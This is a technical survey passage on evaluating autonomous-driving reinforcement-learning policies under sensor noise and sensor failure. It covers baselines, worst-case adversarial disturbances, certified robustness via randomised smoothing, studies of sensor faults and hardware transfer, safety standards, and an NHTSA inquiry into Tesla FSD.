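Without further training, the policy outperformed specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. Two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, use recorded traffic with real perception faults, such as wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear late. Results on these two are better evidence that the policy tolerates realistic errors than a test with the same noise used in training. However, they do not show how much training with noise helped, since the policy also had far more training than most policies.

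The researchers also report that the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. For that test, they removed the noise from the cars' movements, raised the decision rate from about 3 to 15 per second and made each car appear 10 centimetres larger on every side to its own driver. The figure therefore does not measure how well the policy tolerates noise.

### Baselines

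Three simple baselines make a degradation curve much easier to interpret. All of them should use the same traffic seeds as the main test.

**The same policy without information.** The tester replaces each observation with one from an unrelated drive and then adds the usual noise. The values look normal, but they have no connection to the road. If the policy scores no better with its own noisy observations, it gains nothing from them at that noise level. For highway-env's default table, a short extension of the noise wrapper is enough:

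```python
class NoInformation(GaussianNoise):
    def __init__(self, env, sigma, bank, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(env, sigma, **kwargs)
        self.bank = bank              # exact tables from other drives

    def _add(self, obs, sigma):
        other = self.bank[self.rng.integers(len(self.bank))]
        return super()._add(other, sigma)
```

Drawing from recorded tables is better than showing the policy only Gaussian numbers, because the numbers could produce scenes unlike any in training, and the policy might score badly for that reason alone.

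**A constant action.** The tester runs the simulator with the same action at every decision. The default reward formula gives these approximate returns for drives without a crash, ignoring the first seconds of acceleration or braking:

| Action | Speed | highway-fast-v0 | highway-v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOWER | 20 m/s | 20–22 | 27–29 |
| IDLE | 25 m/s | 24–26 | 32–35 |
| FASTER | 30 m/s | 28–30 | 37–40 |

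The actual averages will be lower because some drives end in a crash, especially with FASTER. A useful policy should beat the best of these averages.

Testing a constant action can also show that a safety measure is weak. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues entered their policy in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. They included a baseline in which every road user stood still, and it scored 0.947 for collisions, the same as the trained policy. Its overall score was lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.62 for the policy.

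**A rule-based driver.** Highway-env's own Intelligent Driver Model can serve as this baseline. It calculates acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. The built-in version reads the true state, so using it for the ego vehicle shows what simple rules can achieve with exact data. For a fair comparison under noise, the tester has to calculate v, s and s* from the noisy table and convert the result into FASTER, IDLE or SLOWER.

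Noise tends to make this driver more cautious as long as the car ahead still appears to be ahead. If the desired gap is 30 metres, the last term in the rule is 1 at a reading of 30 metres, 2.25 at 20 metres and 0.56 at 40 metres. Readings that are too short therefore increase braking more than readings that are too long reduce it. If the error is large enough to make the car ahead appear to be behind, the driver ignores that car and accelerates.

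Sabaa and Emam had conventional controllers available but tested only the learned policy under noise. At σ = 0.05, the policy's distance from the path was 1.55 metres, close to the 1.67 metres for a simple steering formula given exact data. Without a test of the formula under the same noise, a reader cannot tell which handles sensor errors better.

A tester can also rescale the degradation curve using a baseline:

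score(σ) = [μ(σ) − μ_baseline] / [μ(0) − μ_baseline]

A score of 1 means noise has not reduced the policy's advantage over the baseline, 0 means the advantage is gone, and a negative score means the baseline is better. If a policy earns 28 without noise and the best constant action earns 20, a noisy return of 24 scores 0.5 and a return of 18 scores −0.25. The score becomes unstable when the policy's noise-free return is barely above the baseline's, so the returns used to calculate the score should appear beside it.

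## Random noise compared with worst-case disturbances

A flat degradation curve shows that a policy tolerates typical random errors of a given size, but a particular error of the same size may still make it crash. A worst-case disturbance is the change to the observation that does the most harm within a size limit. Random noise rarely comes close to this change when the observation contains many numbers.

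### A linear example with 25 inputs

Suppose a policy brakes whenever a score is positive. The score is a weighted sum of the 25 numbers in highway-env's default table, and every weight is either 0.2 or −0.2. In the current scene the score is 0.4, so the policy brakes.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on every input changes the score by the sum of 25 small random amounts, which mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the change is

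0.1 × √(25 × 0.2²) = 0.1

To stop the policy from braking, the noise has to lower the score by four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 decisions. If the score were 0.4 at every decision, a test of 100 episodes of 40 decisions would have an 88% chance of missing the problem.

A chosen disturbance can also change each input by 0.1, but always in the direction that lowers the score:

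25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

The score falls to −0.1, and the policy fails to brake every time.

The chosen disturbance and a typical draw of the noise both have a length of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm), but they differ in direction. With 25 inputs, a random direction is usually within about 12 degrees of perpendicular to the most harmful one, so only about a fifth of the noise's length affects the score. For a linear score with d inputs, the most harmful disturbance has √d times the typical effect of random noise of the same length. This factor is 5 for the default table and 84 for a grayscale image of 84 × 84 pixels.

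Many studies instead limit the largest change to any single input (the ℓ∞ norm). If a policy relies on only one of its 25 inputs, a worst-case error of 0.1 per input then does no more harm than an ordinary Gaussian error of one σ. A limit of 0.5 on the length of the whole error vector (the ℓ2 norm) would allow an error of 0.5 in that one input. Results from studies that use different norms are therefore not comparable, even when both report a limit of 0.1.

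### The state-adversarial formulation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave worst-case disturbances a formal definition. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning, and added two elements:

- B(s) is the set of states that the policy may be shown when the true state is s, for example all readings within a sensor's error limits.
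- The adversary ν is a rule that picks one member of this set, ν(s), for each true state.

The policy chooses its action from ν(s), while the simulator moves the traffic forward from the true state s. The worst-case value of a policy is

V_worst(s) = min over ν of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with ν(s) in B(s)

where E is the average over any randomness in the traffic and the policy. A noise test replaces the minimum with an average over random errors. The usual model of partial observability, p(o | s), cannot express the minimum because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, whatever the policy's weaknesses.

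A policy that performs well with exact observations can still have a low value under worst-case disturbances (V_worst). In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that was optimal without an adversary earned no reward when an adversary altered its observations, while a policy that acted at random still earned some. They also proved that, with such an adversary, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

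They did find a limit on the loss. It is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed disturbance can cause, measured from 0 to 1, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward)

With γ = 0.8 and rewards up to 1, α is 42, but the discounted return cannot exceed 5. The limit is therefore informative only if no disturbance changes the action probabilities by more than about 0.12. A DQN policy is deterministic, so the limit is useless if a disturbance changes the action in even one state. The result is more useful in training, where Zhang and colleagues used it to justify penalizing policies whose actions change too easily.

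### Chosen disturbances in driving simulators

In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested a DQN policy in highway-env against deliberately chosen disturbances, using a standard one-step method to shift the 25 inputs in the direction it estimated to be harmful. They trained the policy on clean observations for 6,000 episodes and ran each test condition for 100 episodes.

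The researchers then tried to repair the observation before it reached the policy. One defence added random noise, another used a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations, and a third kept only the main patterns of variation in the data. An ensemble averaged the three repaired observations.

| Condition | Highway: return | Highway: collision rate | Merge: return | Merge: collision rate |
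|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Disturbance, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Disturbance, one defence | 6.57–7.15 | 0.24–0.26 | 7.83–8.07 | 0.39 |
| Disturbance, ensemble | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The disturbance clearly did serious harm, but no condition used random noise alone, so the table cannot show how much worse a deliberately chosen error is than a random one. The highway figures also do not fit the default settings of highway-v0. Under those settings, every drive without a crash earns at least 26.7, so a policy that crashed in half its drives would average at least 13. The researchers must have used different rewards or episode lengths, or defined collision rate as something other than the share of drives with a crash.

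The ensemble's collision rate of 0.09 is also not a worst case, because the method chose each disturbance to mislead the undefended policy. Disturbances chosen to mislead the ensemble could cause more collisions.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the same policies with both random disturbances and disturbances chosen by an adversary. The policies controlled a car's acceleration during an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO. The adversary was also a trained policy, rewarded only for collisions. They argue that an adversary trained to minimise the driver's return might make the car slow or uncomfortable instead of causing collisions.

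The table shows the share of 200 episodes in which the car completed the turn safely. The limits apply to each input separately. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm like PPO, FNI is designed for safety, and DARRL and IGCARL train against chosen disturbances. IGCARL is the researchers' own method.

| Limit per input | PPO | SAC | FNI | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no disturbance) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
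| 0.01 | 41.3% | 99.2% | 90.4% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

PPO and SAC both had perfect scores without disturbances but differed by 58 percentage points at a limit of 0.01. IGCARL's score rose from 74.5% at a limit of 0.03 to 87.2% at 0.05. This cannot be a true worst-case result for one policy, because the higher limit allows every disturbance that the lower one allows. Either the adversary failed to find the most harmful disturbances at 0.05, or the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit.

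For random noise, Fan and colleagues measured only how much the chosen acceleration changed, not how often the car crashed. The change never exceeded 0.15 for IGCARL and occasionally exceeded 0.2 for DARRL. The random disturbances were also smaller than the worst-case ones, with a total length of 0.05. A worst-case disturbance could change each of about 20 inputs by 0.05, for a total length of about 0.22.

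A third test came closer to an equal comparison. On five observations, the researchers applied disturbances of up to 0.1 in length, either in the direction to which the policy was most sensitive or perpendicular to it. Disturbances in the sensitive direction changed the actions more, as expected from the linear example. A policy trained with TD3, another ordinary algorithm, was the steadiest of the comparison policies in this test, yet it completed only 5% of turns against the adversary at a limit of 0.05. In a drive the researchers examined step by step, the collisions followed several small shifts in a row, which a test of single decisions cannot detect.

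### How noisy copies can support a guarantee

In the linear example, a noise test also shows how large a worst-case disturbance must be to change the decision. If noise flips a share p of decisions in a scene, the score must be Φ⁻¹(1 − p) standard deviations from the threshold, so no disturbance shorter than σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) can change the decision. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ(x), the share of Gaussian values less than x standard deviations above the mean.

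Randomised smoothing extends this reasoning to any policy by changing how the policy decides. It makes many noisy copies of the observation, runs the policy on each and takes the most common action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved, for image classifiers, that no disturbance shorter than R can change the result of such a vote, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

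Here p_A is the share of votes for the winner and p_B is the share for the runner-up. With shares of 90% and 10%, R is 1.28σ.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby observations overlap heavily. If a disturbance moves the observation by one σ, an action with 90% of the votes keeps at least 61%, so it still wins. The formula gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee.

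### CROP on highway-fast-v0

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted randomised smoothing to DQN policies and applied it to highway-fast-v0, among other tasks. CROP averages the DQN's action values instead of counting votes. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. It makes 10,000 copies of the 5 × 5 observation table and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. The network estimates the value of all five actions for every copy, and CROP limits these values to a fixed range.
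3. CROP averages the values for each action and takes the action with the highest average.
4. It lowers the best average and raises the second-best to allow for sampling error.
5. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and puts them in the formula for R in place of p_A and p_B.

At 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 1.2% of the value range. If the average values of the two best actions differ by no more than 2.4% of that range, CROP cannot certify the decision, although it still takes the action with the higher average.

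Suppose the rescaled averages are 0.80 and 0.70. After the allowance, the certified radius is about 0.12σ, or 0.012 when σ = 0.1. With the default ranges, this radius covers an error of 2.4 metres in one car's x, or 14 centimetres in its y, if everything else is exact. The noise used to obtain this guarantee has a standard deviation of 20 metres in x.

Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods at six values of σ from 0.005 to 1.0, with ten episodes of 30 decisions for each. CARRL, which chooses the action with the best guaranteed value, did best at small σ. Policies trained with one version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty kept their actions consistent over a wide range of σ.

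However, a consistent policy can still be unsafe. If a policy chose FASTER in every scene, every vote would be unanimous and its radius would be unlimited. At σ = 0.5 or more, the noisy copies contain almost no usable information about the traffic, so a tester should check that the smoothed policy still drives well before interpreting its radius.

The 95% confidence also applies to each decision separately. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 certificates in an episode are correct may be as low as 21%. Raising the confidence to 99.8% per decision would fix this, and the allowance for sampling error would grow only from 1.2% to about 1.8% of the value range.

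### Guarantees for whole drives

One of CROP's two methods for guaranteeing a minimum return explores every sequence of actions that a disturbance could cause and finds the lowest return among them. With five actions, ten decisions allow up to 9.8 million sequences and 30 allow about 10²¹, so Wu and colleagues stopped at ten decisions in highway-fast-v0. The guarantee also covers only one starting scene.

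The other method uses ordinary noisy drives, with one noise draw per decision, much like a standard noise test. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 drives of 30 decisions for each setting. If a disturbance of length up to ε can occur at every decision, the median return is at least as high as a lower percentile p′ of the returns in those drives:

p′ = Φ(−ε√30/σ)

With σ = 0.1, p′ is the 29th percentile when ε = 0.01 and the 0.3rd percentile when ε = 0.05. When ε exceeds about 0.06, even 10,000 drives are too few to give any guarantee. The method assumes that the adversary does not react to the noise during the drive.

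Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed that assumption. Their adversary can respond to everything that has happened so far, but it has a budget B for the total length of all its disturbances over the episode. If a share p of noisy drives succeeds without the adversary, the share that succeeds with it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as finishing without a collision:

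| Budget B | Guaranteed success if 95% of noisy drives succeed | Guaranteed success if 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 87% | 97% |
| σ | 74% | 91% |
| 2σ | 36% | 63% |
| 3σ | 9% | 25% |

In practice, the tester should replace p with the lower end of its confidence interval.

This formula also covers errors that persist across decisions, but only small ones. In highway-fast-v0, σ = 0.01 corresponds to 2 metres in x. If B = σ, the budget allows a single 2-metre error in one car's x at one decision. A constant bias over 30 decisions can be at most 37 centimetres in that car's x or 2 centimetres in its y.

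Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes to certify policies on two control tasks and two video games. On CartPole and a one-point version of the game Pong, the guaranteed performance of smoothed policies was better than the measured performance of ordinary policies under attack. But the guarantees were weaker in a full game of Pong, which suggests they may also weaken over long drives.

Later work has tightened these guarantees and extended them to other goals. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) criticises CROP's bound on the average return as loose and calculates a tighter one by solving an optimisation problem. The method also works when the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, and when the disturbances affect the actions.

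In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) certified a lower bound on a measure that combines average return with a penalty for variation between episodes, because the average alone can hide rare disasters. They tested the method on CartPole, a simulated moon landing and a machine-replacement problem. Training policies to avoid risk generally improved the guarantee, especially for large disturbances, until the policies became too cautious.

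### Limits of the guarantees

All of these guarantees apply to the smoothed policy, so a car would have to add the noise to its own observations while driving. For CROP's per-decision certificate, it would need thousands of noisy copies of the observation for each decision. The noise can also make ordinary performance much worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing at σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without disturbances to about 65% for every policy tested. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed policy and used the certificate only to check how smoothly it responded to small changes.

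The usual certificate also measures the length of the error in normalised units, which treats 2 metres in x and 12 centimetres in y as equal errors in highway-fast-v0. The tester can instead use a separate, realistic σ for each channel. The same formulas then hold if the tester divides each channel's error by its σ before calculating the length, but the certificate allows no error in a channel with σ = 0.

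Missing an object usually changes the observation by far more than the certified radius. If a vehicle's row becomes empty, its presence value changes from 1 to 0, and that change alone is ten times σ when σ = 0.1. Even a 99.99% success rate in noisy drives would guarantee almost nothing against a disturbance that large.

### Relevance to sensor errors

Zhang and colleagues treat the adversary as a model of the worst measurement error a sensor could make. This is useful because the tester needs to know only the limits of the error, not its distribution or how it changes over time. A policy that is safe for everything in B(s) is safe for any bias or correlated error that stays within B(s).

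The objection to worst-case testing is that real sensor errors are not selected to cause the most harm. In the linear example, independent noise matches the full effect of the worst-case disturbance about once in 3.5 million decisions. At one decision per second, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove for an hour a day would encounter such an error about once a day. But it would encounter two in a row only about once in 9,000 years, and one bad decision often does no harm. Protecting a policy against worst cases can also make it drive worse the rest of the time. Without disturbances, IGCARL was about 4% slower than the fastest policy.

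Tests with independent noise may understate the harm from real errors if those errors are correlated across inputs. For example, an error in the ego vehicle's heading produces a shared rotation in the observations, rather than a change in a random direction among the 25 inputs. If the policy is sensitive to that rotation, the error can do far more harm than independent noise of the same magnitude, and it can last for many decisions.

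A tester can search for such cases among only the errors that a sensor could plausibly make. For example, they could shift the nearest car's x, y, vx and vy by plus or minus two realistic standard deviations and hold the shift constant for a whole episode. That gives 16 combinations, or 3,200 episodes at 200 per combination. The worst combination then needs a second run on new traffic seeds, as does a checkpoint selected for its score.

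## What the tests show about real sensor failure

A search over plausible errors still treats each reading as the true value plus a limited error. A failed sensor's output may not fit this description. Mud on a camera can remove a car from the observation altogether, and a frozen data link can leave the observation showing the car where it was a second ago.

### How sensors fail

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by how long they last. A permanent fault, such as corrupted firmware, stays until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A transient fault, such as a bit flipped by electromagnetic interference, is brief and hard to reproduce. Independent Gaussian noise differs from all three because it changes every number in the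 observation slightly at every step.

The table compares common failures with Gaussian noise in the feature vector:

| Failure | What the policy receives | Does Gaussian noise resemble it? | A closer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage by mud, snow or an insect | No vehicles in one direction | No | Delete all vehicles in one sector for the whole drive |
| Glare | No vehicles near the sun's direction for some seconds | No | Delete vehicles in that direction for several seconds, or whiten the image |
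| Fog and rain | Distant vehicles missing, less accurate distances, some ghosts | Only the distance errors | Shorten the viewing range, increase σ with distance and add brief ghosts |
| Frozen or delayed data | A correct but old observation | No | Repeat or delay earlier observations |
| Miscalibration | All vehicles shifted or rotated together | No | Rotate or shift all positions by a constant amount |
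| Interference | Extra noise, ghosts or short gaps | Only the extra noise | Add bursts of ghosts and missed objects |
| Power loss | Zeros, the last valid reading or an error signal | No | Reproduce what the car's software sends in that case |
| One cause affecting several sensors | Several failures at once | No | Apply the failure to all affected sensors together |

Delayed data cause an error that depends on the relative speed. If a car ahead is 10 m/s slower and the data are half a second old, the gap appears 5 metres longer than it is. A delay always makes a closing gap look too long, whereas Gaussian noise makes it look too short as often as too long. Old data also look normal, so the software needs timestamps to detect them.

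Miscalibration mostly affects distant cars. If a camera points 2 degrees too far to one side, a car 60 metres ahead appears 2.1 metres out of place, which is enough to make it seem to be in the wrong lane.

The effect of a sensor power loss depends on the software between the sensor and the policy. In highway-env's default observation table, rows of zeros mean that there are no other vehicles. If the software replaced missing data with zeros, a sensor without power would look the same to the policy as an empty road.

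Shared causes make simultaneous sensor failures much more common. Suppose two sensors each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as heavy snow, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often.

Two short functions add miscalibration and blockage to the `LastingErrors` wrapper:

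```python
def miscalibrate(rows, degrees):
    a = np.radians(degrees)
    turn = np.array([[np.cos(a), -np.sin(a)],
                     [np.sin(a),  np.cos(a)]])
    return [np.r_[turn @ r[:2], turn @ r[2:]] for r in rows]

def block(rows, centre, width):               # angles in degrees
    def offset(r):
        angle = np.degrees(np.arctan2(r[1], r[0]))
        return abs((angle - centre + 180) % 360 - 180)
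    return [r for r in rows if offset(r) > width / 2]
```

The tester applies them to `rows` just before the line that sorts the vehicles. For example, `block(rows, 0, 40)` hides everything within 20 degrees of straight ahead. Neither a delay nor a gap in detection can be shorter than one decision.

### Missing vehicles, wrong angles and delays

Nascimento and colleagues tested six kinds of failure in closed-loop simulation. An automated car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. A hand-coded controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach one. To create the failures, the researchers changed the list of vehicles just before it reached the controller. All 18,356 runs included ordinary sensor error, even the 8,695 baseline runs with no added failure.

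The published statistics imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs ended in a collision. The odds ratios for each failure translate into these collision rates:

| Added failure | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Implied collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 6.4% |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Camera rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.23 | 2.8% |
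| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| All distances wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 (could be chance) | 1.9% |

These rates understate the harm from a failure that is present. In half of the failure runs, the software randomly determined once, at the start of each run, whether the failure would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs had a failure. The collision rate across all of those runs, with or without a failure, was about 4.8%. If the unaffected runs crashed as often as the baseline, about one in five of the affected runs must have crashed.

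In the other half, the software reset whether the failure was active every 14.5 milliseconds, so the failure flickered on and off. It was again active about 18% of the time, but the collision rate was only about 3.0%. This supports Piazzoni and colleagues' finding that long gaps in detection are worse than short ones.

The direction of an error also mattered. Rotating the camera 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating it left had no detectable effect. Zero-mean noise mixes harmful and harmless directions, so it can hide this difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision.

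A second result raises doubts about the baseline. In the tests of failures that lasted the whole run, the average smallest distance to another car was 1.73 metres less than in the baseline. Only 18% of these runs had a failure, so the affected runs would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer to produce that average, which is impossible because the baseline distance was only 8.6 metres. The baseline runs probably differed from the others in some way besides the absence of failures. Comparisons that leave out the baseline avoid this problem and still show a large effect. The odds of a collision were 13 times as high at a failure probability of 50% as at 1%.

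The exact rates apply only to this controller and intersection. For example, hiding or inventing the third car in the line made collisions less common than in the baseline. The order of failures from most to least dangerous could be different for a learned policy on a motorway.

### Driving without a usable sensor

A policy that loses its view can stop or keep moving blindly, and training affects which it does. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, studied this in a closed-loop simulation of a robot in a maze 10 metres square. In some experiments the robot had a camera, which went black inside a randomly placed zone. In others it had a lidar with 20 readings, and the zone added strong Gaussian noise of up to about 5 metres, so only the camera experiments test complete sensor loss.

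With lidar, a PPO policy trained without noise reached its goal in 83.0% of drives when there was no noise zone, and in 35.2% when the zone measured 7 by 7 metres. A policy trained with zones of 3 by 3 metres did worse without noise, at 68.0%, but better in the large zone, at 54.0%. This looks like a gain in robustness until one counts the crashes. In 100 recorded drives with the large zone:

| PPO policy trained | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
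|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| With small noise zones | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without noise often stayed still in the zone, while the policy trained with noise kept driving and crashed twice as often. This is largely because the reward penalized running out of time as heavily as a crash, so training gave the robot no reason to stop. A car's reward would have to penalize a safe stop less than a collision, and the tester would have to report both stops and collisions.

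The camera experiments had a similar result. On a map without obstacles, the researchers placed a 3-by-3-metre dark zone around the goal. A PPO policy trained without blackouts reached the goal in 5 of 100 drives, and one trained with blackouts reached it in 75. The second policy drove in circles in the dark until it hit the goal. This worked because there was nothing to crash into, but it would be dangerous on a road.

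Training with Gaussian noise may help little when several sensors fail in other ways. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested this in closed-loop CARLA drives in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. Their policies used a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings. The researchers disturbed up to five inputs with Gaussian noise, glare, sudden changes in brightness or contrast, or old frames. A policy trained with Gaussian noise was more stable than an ordinary one under moderate Gaussian noise, but its score still fell noticeably as more inputs failed.

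The paper's own method compares each input with the world model's prediction and ignores inputs that differ too much from it. Its performance fell the least as failures accumulated, but old frames still lowered the score of every policy tested, including this one.

In a separate test with a single input, corrupting a larger share of the observations generally did more harm than making each corruption stronger. A noise test that varies only σ would not show this, because it corrupts every observation.

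The policies handled sensor failure better in these tests than they would on a real car. At least one input always stayed intact, so the tests didn't cover failures that affect every input at once. Several inputs were bird's-eye views drawn by the simulator, with roads and surrounding vehicles already marked. No real sensor provides such a view directly, and when one of these views is lost, another still contains much of the same information.

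### Pixel noise and fog in recorded drives

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports an open-loop test of Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model uses camera images and the car's recent movement to plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds and write a short explanation. The researchers disturbed all camera images at once in 1,996 recorded drives and measured the average distance between the planned path and the one the car had driven.

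| Disturbance | Average path error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |
| Brightness reduced to 40% | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Simulated dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |

Mild noise had no detectable effect on the average error (p = 0.637), while the heaviest noise raised it by 15%. Some individual drives changed more than the average did. In one example, the model's explanation for its driving was that it was keeping its distance from the car ahead. When heavy noise was added, the explanation became that nothing on the road needed attention. Noise in the raw image had produced something like a missed object, which Gaussian noise in a feature vector cannot do.

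The changed explanations at σ = 10 are harder to interpret because the researchers counted any difference in wording, and the model chose its words partly at random. They used the same random seed for both versions of each drive, but a tiny change in word probabilities can still produce a different sentence. Running the undisturbed images with two different seeds would show how often the wording changes without added noise.

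Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report that heavy noise changed the planned path by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of drives. They consider this enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but their formula combines the differences at all 64 points along the path. A combined difference of 5 metres corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 metres per point, so many of these changes would have kept the car in its lane.

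Because the test was open-loop, it cannot show how often the car would have crashed. A small error might disappear at the next decision or grow as the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Dense fog had a smaller effect than heavy noise, but this is weak evidence about real fog because the fog was synthetic and the noise was independent from frame to frame.

### Evidence from physical machines

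Few studies test noise-trained policies on hardware, and the two described here did not test sensor failure. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019), Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues used model cars in a 1:25 scale city. Two cars controlled by a PPO policy each led a group of other cars into a roundabout. The researchers trained seven policies in simulation: one without noise, three with Gaussian noise and three against an adversary, a second policy rewarded for making the first one fail. The noise or the adversary disturbed the observations, the actions or both.

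| Training | Trials | Travel time saved | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Gaussian, observations | 18 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Gaussian, actions | 37 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Gaussian, both | 26 | −9.2% | 0 |
| Adversary, observations | 26 | 9.6% | 10 |
| Adversary, actions | 23 | 6.4% | 0 |
| Adversary, both | 29 | 6.3% | 0 |

Time saved is relative to traffic without any learned policy. Chalaki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transferred considerably better than Gaussian noise. The table supports this for travel time but not for safety, because all the crashes involved an adversarially trained policy that accelerated especially hard.

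The policy trained without noise also saved more time than any of those trained with Gaussian noise, so there is no sign that Gaussian noise helped the transfer. The absence of crashes does not prove much, because the true crash rate could still be as high as 9% after 32 trials without a crash, or 15% after 18. Each training method also produced only one policy.

The main limitation for road vehicles is that the model cars had no sensors of their own for this task. A motion-capture system above the city measured their positions, and a central computer ran the policy. The experiment shows that a policy can work with real motors, wheels and small timing differences, but it provides no evidence about dirty cameras or missed detections.

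Curcio and colleagues also tested their statistically verified policies on a real cart with a pole and a real quadrotor, and their results are more favourable to training with noise. They trained one version of each policy without noise and another with 5% noise in the observations and 1% noise in the actions. From a starting position 10 centimetres off target, the noise-trained cart policy settled in 58 steps (1.2 seconds), compared with 770 steps (15.4 seconds) for the version trained without noise. The noise-trained quadrotor policy also followed its route more accurately than the other version, both in still air and with a large fan blowing.

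These results suggest that noise in training can make a policy smoother on real hardware. They do not show which kind of noise helped, because the researchers always used both kinds together. The observation noise was a percentage of each reading, so it almost vanished when the pole was upright and the cart was on target. The fan pushed the machines but left the sensor data intact, and a motion-capture system tracked the quadrotor. A road vehicle would need a comparable test with its own sensors, including cases where some fail.

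### Safety standards and the Tesla inquiry

Two international standards divide the problem by whether something has broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a cut cable or a frozen processor. It recommends fault injection, most strongly for functions with the strictest safety requirements. Engineers cause a fault on purpose and check that the car detects it and reaches a safe state in time.

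ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A camera with no fault may still miss a pedestrian when facing a low sun. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system under them, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A noise test can provide a small part of the evidence for this. Neither standard sets a value of σ at which a policy passes.

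The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Electrek, the inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars and includes nine crashes with FSD switched on, one of them fatal. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the camera images.

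The inquiry has reached the engineering analysis, the last stage before the regulator either closes a case or seeks a recall. In July 2026, the regulator requested material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", due by 12 August. Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, still described the inquiry as active on 5 December 2026. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is only weak evidence of the current status.

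The regulator has not concluded that the lack of radar caused the crashes. The nine crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate without data on how far these cars drove in poor visibility. But the case illustrates how sensors can fail from a shared cause. Fog can affect every camera at once, so adding cameras gives little protection. A Gaussian noise test with independent errors in each input would not reproduce this simultaneous effect.

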